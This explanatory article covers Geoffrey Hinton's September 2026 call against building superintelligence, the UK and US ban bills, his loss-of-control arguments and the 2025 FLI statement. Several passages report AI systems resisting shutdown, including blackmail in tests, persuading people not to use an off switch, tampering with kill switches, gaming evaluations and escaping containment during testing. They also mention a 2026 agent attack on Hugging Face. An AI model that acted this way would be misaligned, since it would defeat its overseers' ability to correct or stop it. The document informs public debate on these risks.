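# Geoffrey Hinton's September 2026 call to ban superintelligence

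## What Hinton said in September 2026

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for research on neural networks, the technology behind most of today's artificial intelligence. In early September 2026 he warned that it would be "very foolish" to develop superintelligence now because there is no scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Times of London had reported the warning by 7 September. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence in the United Kingdom. US Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill with the same aim on the previous Thursday.

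### The basic terms

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers give it examples instead of writing the rules it follows, and a training procedure adjusts the connections little by little until the outputs are right. The finished network may work very well even though its developers cannot explain in detail why, and much of the worry about safety comes from this.

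A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a new one called Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that Sanders announced his bill the same day. People can use such a model as a chatbot, which answers one question at a time, or as an agent, which pursues a task over many steps, using software tools with little human direction. An agent told to fix a faulty program may read the files, rewrite some code, run it, hit an error and try again, for hours if necessary. An agent can therefore take wrong actions as well as give wrong answers.

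Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers and users intend. RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported Hinton's example of how it can fail. A system needs subgoals to achieve a large goal, and it may adopt some that nobody had in mind. If people told a system to get rid of climate change and said nothing more, it might work out that the best way "is just to get rid of people".

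Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests. A badly aligned system that its operators can still switch off doesn't meet that definition. It is a faulty product, which engineers routinely deal with. Hinton's September warning was about systems that people can't switch off because the systems are more capable than they are.

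Superintelligence has no agreed definition. Web Summit's *Godfather of AI* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. Journalists tend to define it more loosely. In covering Hinton's remarks, the Daily Mail described it as the point at which an AI system becomes more powerful than any person, company or nation, a definition based on power rather than ability. The difference matters much more in a statute than in a news story, because a court has to decide what the word covers.

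### Why people listened to him

In 2012, at the University of Toronto, Hinton and two graduate students built a neural network that could identify basic objects in pictures. Fortune (2024) describes that breakthrough as the intellectual foundation of many current uses of AI. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later became chief scientist at OpenAI. Google paid $44 million for the company Hinton had started based on the work, and he split his time between Google and the university for the next ten years. He and two other AI pioneers won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

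Hinton left Google in 2023. He told Zhao (2025) in an interview that he had always planned to retire at 75, but timed his departure so that he could speak freely to a New York Times reporter on 1 May. This differs a little from the usual account, in which he resigned in order to sound the alarm. Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that he also wrote on Twitter that he had not left to criticise Google, which he said "has acted very responsibly". He now regards warning people about AI, rather than further research, as his job.

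The warning came from a man who had helped to invent the technology and no longer had an employer to protect. He had also publicly changed his mind. Smithsonian magazine reports that for years Hinton thought neural networks inferior to the way human brains work, and he once expected machines to need up to 50 years to outsmart people. The progress of the five years before 2023 persuaded him otherwise. This background does not make him a reliable forecaster, because knowing how networks learn does not give anyone a tested method for predicting what much more capable ones will do. Jensen Huang, the head of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, criticized Hinton's predictions in the autumn of 2026. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) covers Hinton's reply.

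His proposals have hardened over time. At the Collision technology conference in Toronto, soon after he left Google, he urged the big companies to test for dangerous outcomes and prevent them, and complained that 99 very smart people were trying to make AI better for every one working on how to stop it from doing harm. In August 2025, he wanted companies to give AI "maternal instincts" by engineering models to care for and protect people (Fortune, 2026). In April 2026, he told a conference in Geneva that opponents of regulation "want a very fast car with no steering wheel" (Tuoi Tre News, 2026).

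In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, listed Hinton among the notable signatories of its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories want a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

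### The words, and how he came to issue them

In the first of two sentences, Hinton called it very foolish to develop superintelligence now, when there is no scientific consensus on whether people can keep it under control and develop it safely. In the second, he said that losing control of an AI more intelligent than us could have catastrophic consequences "and even lead to the extinction of humanity". The Times article was not available to check, so apart from "very foolish" the wording is translated back into English from Russian news reports and probably differs slightly from the original.

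Hinton's words are more likely to have come from a prepared statement than from the interview with The Times that many accounts describe. The fullest version of the quotation appears in *"Крестный отец ИИ" выступил с пугающим прогнозом* (2026), a translation of the Daily Mail's 7 September report by the Russian site ИноСМИ. The Daily Mail's reporter, Shivali Best, wrote that Hinton's statement came in support of the bill that Sobel was to present the next day and that ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group, had drafted. ControlAI published its own statement, with the draft bill attached, around midday in London on 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel had already announced in PoliticsHome that he would table the bill in September, so those involved knew of the timing in advance.

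Two rival newspapers carried the same sentence on the same day, as one would expect if a campaign had sent the quotation to newsrooms. Neither the Daily Mail's report nor the Russian reports that credit The Times mention a question, a setting or an interviewer, which coverage of an exclusive interview would be more likely to include. A Times journalist may also have spoken to Hinton, but it is safer to call the quotation a statement than part of an interview.

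If Best's account is right, Hinton had also moved closer to ControlAI over the previous nine months. In December 2025, California Insider corrected an article that had wrongly named him and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, as backers of the group's campaign.

Much of the coverage attributed more to Hinton than his two sentences contain. The Daily Mail reported in its headline that he had called on the government to ban the development of superintelligent systems, but the quotation does not contain the word "ban" or mention a government or a bill. The headline is the newspaper's summary of his position, and a fair enough one, given what he had signed in October 2025 and that he apparently offered the words in support of a bill to prohibit superintelligence.

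Some summaries also attributed to Hinton the claim that no company can build superintelligence safely, which is further from the text. He said there is no scientific consensus that it can be done safely, which doesn't mean scientists have shown it to be impossible. His word "now" allows for a later consensus, as does "until" in the statement signed in 2025. In the second sentence, he describes what loss of control could lead to but gives no probability.

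Hinton did discuss a number that week, but in a separate interview with the BBC. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, had put the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Asked about this, Hinton replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" to him, and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026), a report in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, prints both remarks in full but introduces them by saying that Hinton told the BBC the probability was over 10%. This presents his hesitant comment on Hubinger's figure as his own forecast.

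A week after the Times report, Wood (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that Hinton had also joined calls for a slowdown, an agreed limit on how fast AI capabilities advance. This is a weaker demand than a ban. In Wood's summary, Hinton again calls the risk of losing control significant and says the experts' odds are guesswork.

### How the story travelled

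Russian outlets reported the warning within hours, and three of them gave rather different accounts of it. Life.ru's *«Утрата контроля — катастрофа»* (2026) credited The Times but kept only the sentence about extinction. It left out the words about foolishness and consensus, as well as the British bill, so readers saw the prediction without the proposal. It added that Hinton had earlier claimed to see signs of human-like self-awareness in AI, a far more disputed matter that was not part of his September remarks.

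State television's news site gave a much fuller account. Вести.ru's *Крестный отец ИИ предупредил о риске разработки суперинтеллекта для человечества* included both remarks, named ControlAI and Sobel, and said that the warning came a day before the bill. It also called the warning alarmist and the bill's chances illusory, because the government did not support it. "Alarmist" is an opinion, but the assessment of the bill matches what British specialists wrote. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a briefing by the law firm Pinsent Masons, says that private members' bills, which come from individual legislators rather than ministers, very rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported on the day the bill was introduced that the government would not back it but had not ruled out narrower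 measures on national security.

ИноСМИ, working from the Daily Mail, kept the full quotation, the link to the bill and the headline about a ban. The Daily Mail story also included older material. It contrasted Hinton with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had told the US Senate in May 2025 that European-style rules would be disastrous. It ended with a remark Hinton had made in 2025, that people must resist those in the technology industry who say AI should not be regulated at all. Readers could mistake that remark for part of the new statement, but it concerns regulation in general, and most people who would agree with it have never called for a ban.

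### Chronology, October 2025 to November 2026

- 22 October 2025: The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence appears, with Hinton among the signatories.
- December 2025: More than 100 British parliamentarians back ControlAI's call for rules on the most advanced AI.
- 3 September 2026: Sanders announces a US bill to ban superintelligence permanently; OpenAI releases Astra.
- 7 September 2026: The British press carries Hinton's warning, and ControlAI publishes the draft of Sobel's bill.
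- 8 September 2026: Sobel introduces the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and the government declines to support it.
- 11 September 2026: More than 70 MPs and peers ask the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, as Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports.
- 16 September 2026: Hinton addresses a briefing for US senators at the Capitol, an event that Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, mentions.
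- 16 October 2026: Constantin reports that Hinton has joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.
- 13 November 2026: Date due for the second reading of Sobel's bill, the first full debate on its principles.
- 20 November 2026: Hinton warns of an AI "Chernobyl" in an interview with Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

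## Hinton's case for a ban

Hinton has made his case in pieces, mostly in interviews. He argues that AI systems more intelligent than people will probably arrive within about a decade. A system with a goal works out subgoals, and for most goals these include staying switched on and gaining more control. There are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and nobody knows how to make a more intelligent system care about people. If people lost control of one, they would not get it back. He concludes that nobody should build superintelligence until someone has solved these problems.

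### Smarter systems within a decade

On 14 September 2026 Hinton told ABC Radio in Australia that most experts now expect AI to exceed human intelligence within ten years, Wood reports. At a conference in New York in late May, he had explained why he expects this himself, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*. A program that plays Go can generate its own training material. Mathematics is similar, Hinton said, because a system can propose a conjecture, test it and learn from its failures. He thinks language models can do something like this with ordinary knowledge. If a model reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another belief, it can learn from the contradiction without any new data.

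This is a good reason to expect fast progress in mathematics but a weaker reason to expect it in every field. Losing a game of Go shows that a program played worse than its opponent, but a contradiction shows only that at least one of its beliefs is false. Finding out which one may take an experiment.

"More intelligent than people" is also a lower bar than superintelligence. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones, could close that gap quickly. On 28 September Hinton put his name to a paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, along with Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Huxiu's *AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, the paper calls the evidence preliminary and acknowledges that shortages of computing power or data, long training runs and tasks that are hard to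 automate could all slow the process. In November Hinton told Kennedy that he thought AI was close to developing its own successors without human help.

Sceptics often reply that the industry exaggerates what its products can do. Sir Richard Dearlove, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, raised this objection with Hinton in July 2025 on the podcast he co-hosts, citing a report by the AI evaluation group METR. In the transcript, One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), Hinton concedes that people sometimes see more intelligence in these systems than they have, but says critics called neural networks overhyped for many years and were wrong. His point about the critics is fair, but it doesn't address the report. Later results are a better reply. On the morning of Hinton's New York talk, an AI system had settled a problem posed by the mathematician Paul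 Erdős, using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, objected to Hinton's claim in the same talk that researchers are creating new beings. Marcus replied that they are creating "interactive fiction", trained to predict the language of actual beings. Lichtenberg writes that if Marcus is right, much of the urgency disappears. That doesn't follow, because a system can do great harm without any inner life if it pursues a goal competently enough. Hinton believes that chatbots already have something like subjective experience, but he could give up that belief and keep the rest of his argument.

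### Goals that lead to other goals

Hinton's simplest example of a subgoal is getting to an airport. He told One Decision that a system given the goal of getting from Britain to North America can work out, without being told, that it needs to get to an airport. The ability to form subgoals is harmless here, and an agent without it would be of little use.

Staying switched on is a subgoal of the same kind, because a system can't finish a job if someone switches it off. Control over money, computers or people also helps with nearly any job. A system could therefore act as if it feared death or wanted power even if no developer had programmed it to.

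Hinton partly agrees with the objection that a really intelligent system would know what people meant. In a 24 September interview with the Atlantic, summarised by Ma, he returned to his example of an AI that tackles climate change by getting rid of people. He said a moderately intelligent system would settle on that, but a really smart one would realise that people had asked because they wanted a better world to live in, and so probably didn't want it to get rid of them.

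But understanding what people want is different from caring about it. A clever lawyer may know exactly what both sides of a contract intended and still exploit the wording. Hinton said of current systems that "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them". He added that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people "because that's the way to get stuff done".

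The argument establishes that self-preservation and control are useful to a system, but not that any particular system will defy its instructions to pursue them. A person with a deadline has a reason to avoid interruptions, but normally still lets the boss interrupt. How far an AI system would go depends on its training, and researchers can find out only by testing it. Hinton points to tests in which models threatened blackmail to avoid shutdown, and to the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

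Other specialists think Hinton is worried about the wrong thing. Cristian Canton, a former head of AI at Meta who now runs AI research at Spain's national supercomputing centre, told del Castillo (2026), in *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*, that AI is not going to kill us all and that the real risk is misuse by people with bad intentions. Hinton worries about such people too, and named Vladimir Putin as someone who might give an AI harmful goals, but he argues that a system could also derive a dangerous subgoal from an innocent request. Both dangers may be real, but someone who shares Canton's view would want to restrict what people can do with existing models before banning a future one.

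### Whether people could keep control

*Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, by mindrevolution, reports that Hinton challenged listeners of the Big Technology podcast to name one case where "a smarter thing has been controlled by a dumber one". He had made the same point on BBC Radio 4 in December 2024, according to Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024). He said that people have never had to manage anything smarter than themselves and would be like three-year-olds next to such an AI.

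There are partial examples of less intelligent people controlling more intelligent ones. Ministers direct scientists who know far more than they do, and company boards dismiss brilliant executives. These arrangements work because the difference in intelligence is small, whereas Hinton has a much larger one in mind, and because the people in charge have courts, police and rival experts to help them. Still, the shortage of examples is weaker evidence than it sounds, because developers decide what an AI system learns from. Nature offers no precedent for this, encouraging or otherwise, since no animal ever trained a cleverer creature that it then had to live with.

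Kate McCann, the podcast's other host, asked whether people couldn't switch such a system off at the wall. Hinton called this the obvious sensible question and said that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had suggested a big off button. Hinton objected that a system more intelligent than people would be very good at persuading whoever guards the button not to press it. He said it might also tamper with whatever the button sets off, particularly if it was already assigning work to data centres.

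He returned to the subject in September 2026, telling CNN that a "kill switch" won't hold up in the long run. That week, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026), a Republican senator tried to fast-track a bill giving the US government the power to shut down dangerous AI systems, but a single objection from a fellow Republican stopped it. Hinton's point is a reason not to rely on a kill switch forever, but it doesn't rule out having one now, since one can work well against today's systems.

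In 2025, Dearlove asked Hinton whether AI could keep AI under control. Hinton said the only hope was for those with the most resources to build powerful, benevolent systems that would keep malicious ones in check. He was less keen on the idea when Nayeema Raza asked him a similar question on her podcast, Smart Girl Dumb Questions, on 6 October 2026. According to Huxiu's account, he said AI can help to test and monitor other AI, but people should not also hand over decisions about values and government. The two answers are consistent only if someone first learns how to build benevolent systems, so using AI as a guard doesn't solve the original problem.

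Raza also asked whether a model could escape from a company that had judged it too dangerous to release. Hinton wasn't sure. A model stored as a file does nothing, he said, and the danger begins when the company runs it to test it. Whether it escapes then depends on whether the test environment can contain it. A sufficiently capable system might therefore escape before the company decides not to release it.

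### Making an AI system care about people

Hinton likes to compare the present state of AI to owning a cute tiger cub. The owner is safe only if the grown tiger won't want to kill, because it will be able to. He used the image on CBS in 2025, as Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports, and again on One Decision. For the same reason, he has little interest in listing ways a superintelligence might do harm. Asked for some on ABC Radio, he mentioned engineered viruses, mass manipulation and attacks on banks, power and water, then said the list missed the point, which is to make sure the system never wants to do such things.

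Developers can't simply write in a rule that the system must love people, because a neural network learns its behaviour from data. Hinton says this gives them about as much control over it as parents have over a child. The data includes a great deal of lying, manipulation and violence, and he has complained that chatbots learn from everything on the web, even the diaries of serial killers.

Developers try to correct this afterwards with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards the outputs they prefer. According to Huxiu, Hinton worries that a clever enough system may instead learn how to pass the evaluation. An honest system and one that has become good at seeming honest may look the same from outside. Hinton compares the procedure to raising a child among liars and then telling the child to be truthful. He would rather start with examples of good behaviour and introduce the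 bad ones later, but nobody has shown that this would be enough for a superintelligence.

His best-known proposal is still the one he made in August 2025, to give models "maternal instincts" so that they want to care for people rather than gain power over them. A mother and her baby are a familiar exception to his rule about intelligence and control, since the baby gets her to do a great deal for it because she cares. By October 2026 he was saying more bluntly that humanity is "toast" unless AI systems care about us (IBTimes UK, *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught*, 2026).

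Hinton would probably agree that the proposal is a goal without a method, since he says nobody knows how to do it. A less obvious difficulty is that mothers overrule their children all the time, for the children's own good. If even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control, as he told the Atlantic, a maternal one might keep people safe and well while making their decisions for them. That would be much better than extinction, but many people would not want it.

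He doubts that the industry will get even that far. In New York he compared the race between AI companies to the competition between warring bands of chimps that, in his account, shaped human nature by favouring loyalty to one's own group and cruelty to others. Companies compete on intelligence, so he expects them to produce systems that "aren't nice". He said that nobody was putting much effort into making the systems care. This is an exaggeration, because Anthropic, for one, has people working on alignment. But Hubinger, who leads them, puts the risk of extinction at more than 10%, so the team's existence is not very reassuring.

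### No second chance

"If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," Hinton told the Guardian in an interview that Constantin covers. Engineers have usually made new machines safe by building them, watching some fail and correcting the design. That method works only if somebody can still correct the design after the failure.

A critic could answer that weaker systems already misbehave in ways that people survive, so researchers will have many failures to learn from before the final one. Hinton treats the incidents of 2026 as warnings of this kind. But nobody knows whether a method that works on a weaker system will work on a stronger one, especially if the stronger one can tell when it is being tested. In any case, the critic's answer is a reason to keep studying existing models, but hardly a reason to build a superintelligence to find out how it behaves.

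### The odds

Hinton usually refuses to give a precise probability. On ABC Radio in September 2026, he said the chance of losing control was well above 1 per cent and well below 99 per cent. He told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes this remark alongside other people's estimates, which range from AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent to AI pioneer Yann LeCun's view that such an outcome is "a lot less likely" than nuclear holocaust.

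The media have nevertheless collected a series of figures from Hinton for the chance of AI destroying us, most often 10% to 20%. The exception is in the headline of an October 2026 interview, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), where he says he is not a doomer and puts the chance at 1%.

| Date | Hinton's estimate | Of what | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10% to 20% | Extinction within three decades | Protothema |
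| 2025 | More than 1% and less than 99%; as a "wild guess", 10% to 20% | AI taking control from people | Fortune |
| June 2026 | 10% to 20% | Extinction within 30 years | Lichtenberg |
| 14 September 2026 | Well above 1% and well below 99% | AI escaping human control | Wood |
| 21 October 2026 | 1% | AI destroying us | Alpañés |
| 20 November 2026 | "A significant chance" | AI exterminating mankind | Kennedy |

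Hinton's estimates vary partly because the question varies. AI could take control without killing everyone, so a lower figure for extinction than for takeover would make sense. That doesn't explain the drop from 10% or more to 1%, since both figures refer to the end of humanity. Perhaps the headline shortened his usual "more than 1%", or perhaps he was more optimistic that day. None of these numbers deserves much weight, as he says himself.

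### What the case for waiting depends on

Jensen Huang had complained that the 10% to 20% figure was "not grounded on science". Hinton answered in the Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison is persuasive partly because someone who stays off the bus avoids any crash and loses only a little time. But a country that decides not to build superintelligence could still suffer if another country builds it, and the delay might be very long.

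A simple inequality, which is the author's own and not Hinton's, separates these points. Let p₀ be the probability of a catastrophe if developers build superintelligence now, and p₁ the probability if they build it after a delay. Let L be the loss in a catastrophe and C the cost of the delay, for instance in medical treatments that arrive later. The expected loss from building now is p₀ × L, and the expected loss from waiting is p₁ × L + C. Waiting is the better choice when

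(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

The case for a delay therefore depends on how much it would lower the risk and how much would be lost by waiting. Someone who thinks a delay would halve a 2% risk has a reason to wait if the losses from waiting are less than 1% of L, but even a 50% risk is no reason to wait for someone who thinks a delay wouldn't change it. The size of the risk matters only because it limits how much risk a delay can remove.

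Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, and a safe superintelligence would prevent 6 million deaths a year, roughly a tenth of all deaths. A delay that lowered the risk from 10% to 5% would save 400 million lives on average, enough to justify waiting 66 years. A delay that lowered it only to 9.9% would save 8 million, enough to justify waiting 16 months. Someone who knew only that the risk was 10% could not choose between these policies.

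Anyone who also counts future generations will put L far higher. Then C hardly matters, and the case for delay depends almost entirely on whether it would lower the risk at all. It would if researchers used the time to learn how to make AI care about people, but it could raise the risk if careful developers stopped and careless ones carried on.

Hinton has said more about how large the risk is than about how far a delay would reduce it. His most relevant remark came in November, when he told Kennedy that people could still do a lot to prevent the worst but were not putting nearly enough effort into learning to share the planet with a superintelligence. If he is right, a delay would help, provided somebody funded that work. He was also unconvinced by the argument that Anthropic should press on in case China builds superintelligence first, though he raised the alternative, slowing everything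 down, as a question.

### How his position has moved since 2023

When Hinton left Google, he warned about AI but proposed no plan. "I'm just sounding the alarm," he said in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*. That November, on a New Yorker podcast episode with "far too late" in its title, he said it was not unreasonable to wish AI would go away, "but it's not going to happen". Asked what people should do, he said he didn't know. According to The New Yorker's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he hoped smart young people would work on whether anyone could prevent AI from ever wanting to take over.

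In July 2025, Hinton was just as sure that AI development would continue. When Dearlove suggested a treaty on the model of nuclear disarmament, Hinton said it wouldn't work because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, which are only good for blowing things up, has too many good uses for anyone to give it up. He said monitoring would be harder too, because inspectors would need access to a country's servers and no country would grant it. He did think that rival powers could cooperate on preventing an AI takeover, as the United States and the Soviet Union had on preventing nuclear war. But he said the only hope was to work out how to develop a benevolent superintelligent AI.

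Three months later he signed the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. This looks like a real change, from hoping that developers would find a way to make superintelligence benevolent to insisting that they find one before they build it. In the July interview he seemed to take it for granted that superintelligence was coming, which doesn't quite support the reading that he had always thought it could be avoided even as other AI development continued.

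Hinton has also become more critical of the companies. In March 2026 he said they were chasing short-term profits and not thinking about where AI would end up, according to Rogelberg's *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (2026). Alpañés writes that Hinton used to explain his own work with Oppenheimer's line that people go ahead with something "technically sweet", and that he now admits to some regret. A TechRadar headline that autumn, *It might be that we would have been better off never developing*, presents him as wondering whether AI should exist at all.

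Hinton's view of the problem has changed very little since 2023, when he wanted people to find out whether they could stop AI from wanting to take over.

### The briefing of US senators

On 16 September 2026, eight days after Sobel introduced his bill in London, Hinton spoke to US senators in a closed meeting at the Capitol. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reported beforehand that Bernie Sanders had called the meeting to discuss the "extraordinary dangers" of AI and had opened it to both parties. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed two other speakers: Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

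As he left a closed session at the Capitol, Hinton said there was "perhaps a year" left to set limits, according to the Greek version of his remarks in Fourlis (2026), *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*. In October he spoke of one or two years. Both figures refer to the time left to prepare laws and safety tests, not to when AI might destroy anyone.

Hinton told the Atlantic that an argument comparing AI regulation with the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American agency that decides whether a medicine is safe enough to sell, was well received in the room. A drug company has to gather evidence that its product is safe and submit it to reviewers outside the company. AI companies mostly release a model first and deal with the problems afterwards, so regulating them like drug companies would move the burden of proof from the public to the developer.

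Hinton told Raza that the briefing had left him slightly more optimistic about politicians, but that the senators who came were the ones already worried. His caution was justified, as bipartisan talks on an AI safety bill had stalled by 29 September. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

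### Whether a ban fits with approval before release

The interview with Raza on 6 October makes it harder to describe Hinton simply as a supporter of a ban. Huxiu reports him saying that AI will not stop because it is too useful and too profitable, that the choice between racing ahead and stopping altogether is unrealistic, and that some companies and countries would hold back while others wouldn't. He wanted AI to need approval before release, as medicines do. He gave Amodei's recent proposal for a slowdown an A, and an A+ for the courage to make it. Huxiu's article is a retelling in Chinese with much of the writer's own commentary, so its exact emphasis may not be Hinton's. But he had said similar things to the Atlantic two weeks earlier, arguing that regulation should work like a steering wheel rather than brakes and that its whole point "is not to stop people developing things".

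Much of this is compatible with a ban on superintelligence. Most AI isn't superintelligence, so a government could ban superintelligence and allow the rest. Requiring approval can also amount to a ban. If a regulator may approve only systems that their developers have shown to be safe, and nobody can show that a superintelligence is safe, the regulator has to refuse it. The refusal would last until the science improved, as would the prohibition that the signatories of the 2025 statement want.

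The two policies differ most in when they take effect. Approval before release comes after a company has built and run the system. By Hinton's reasoning, that is too late for a superintelligence, because the danger begins when the company starts testing it. The comparison with medicines can be extended to testing, since American drug companies also need the FDA's permission before they first test a new drug on people. An equivalent rule for AI would require permission before a developer trained or ran a system above some level of ability. That rule would be very close to the kind of ban he supported in 2025, and it would certainly stop some development.

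Hinton has not said which version he means. He has consistently said that building superintelligence now would be foolish, and he told the Atlantic that a voluntary slowdown by the companies would be better than nothing but not good enough. When he goes into detail, though, he talks about independent evaluators and approval, and says very little about how a prohibition would work. Supporters of a ban can fairly cite him in support of their aim, but they have less reason to cite him in support of any particular bill.

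## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and public support for a ban

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Hinton endorsed in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". It sets two conditions for lifting the ban. There must be a broad consensus among scientists that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence would therefore stay illegal if the public didn't want it, even if scientists agreed it was safe.

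In a short paragraph above the sentence, the Future of Life Institute describes superintelligence as AI that would be far better than any person at "essentially all cognitive tasks". It lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to national security risks and possible extinction. It says the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" that more and more experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. People who privately agree would then know they are not alone. The institute's press release used a slightly weaker definition, AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks.

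### Who signed, and who did not

The institute launched the 2025 Statement on 22 October. The first signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, another leading AI researcher, as well as five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed, as did a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The range of signatories is good evidence that the view isn't confined to one party or profession, but not about whether anyone could control a superintelligence, because most of the famous signatories have no special knowledge of that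 question.

The heads of the leading AI companies were not among the signatories the institute named at the launch. In May 2023, three of them, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had signed a milder, one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They could sign that without changing what their companies did, but signing the 2025 Statement would have meant asking governments to outlaw something that several of the companies openly aim to build.

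In March 2023 the institute had also organised a letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the 2025 Statement, compares the three texts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He places the 2025 Statement between the other two because it is more prescriptive than a statement of priorities but would not restrict ordinary AI. He thinks the pause letter did lasting harm, as opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about future systems.

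More than 15,000 people signed on the first day, according to the Future of Life Institute. The count was 32,214 when Mowshowitz wrote and passed 50,000 that autumn. The Statement's page later showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from Ekō, an online campaign group that ran the same petition. The total can't show whether the second condition holds, because signers choose themselves and nobody counts the people who would have refused.

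### The Statement and Hinton's September remarks

Hinton's two sentences of September 2026 follow the 2025 Statement closely in one respect and leave out about half of it.

| Point | 2025 Statement | Hinton, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What should happen | Governments should prohibit development | Developing it now is "very foolish"; no mention of a prohibition |
| For how long | Until both conditions hold | "Now", with no explicit end |
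| Scientific consensus | A condition for going ahead | Missing at present, which is his reason |
| Public support | A condition for going ahead | No mention |
| Loss of control | One of several concerns, in the context paragraph | The main danger |
| Extinction | The last concern in the list | A possible result of losing control |
| Jobs, liberties, national security | In the list of concerns | No mention |

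Hinton repeats the 2025 statement's demand for scientific consensus. His blunt verdict is new, and he gives more prominence to the argument that a system more intelligent than people would lead to loss of control and then to extinction. He does not mention the statement's second condition, public support. This omission matters because, if safety were the only test, a consensus among experts would be enough for a company to go ahead, whatever anyone else thought. There is no sign that Hinton has abandoned the condition, though, and he may have left it out because a newspaper quotation has to be short.

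Hinton's condition may also differ from the one in the 2025 Statement. The signatories want agreement that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, which depends on how developers behave as well as on what is technically possible. A company in a hurry could skip a safety method that works. Hinton's remark, at least after translation through Russian, is about whether people *can* develop it safely, which is an easier condition to meet. Lord Hunt also changed "will" to "can" when he paraphrased the Statement in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* in February 2026. Someone drafting a law would have to choose between the two conditions.

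### Complaints about the conditions

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked how anyone could prove a superintelligence safe without first building it. He reasoned that under a ban on building one until it is proven safe, somebody would need special permission to build it and find out. He expected this to be an official institution, probably under a group of governments, which already have armies and police. Ball called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", in a passage quoted by the Marketing AI Institute.

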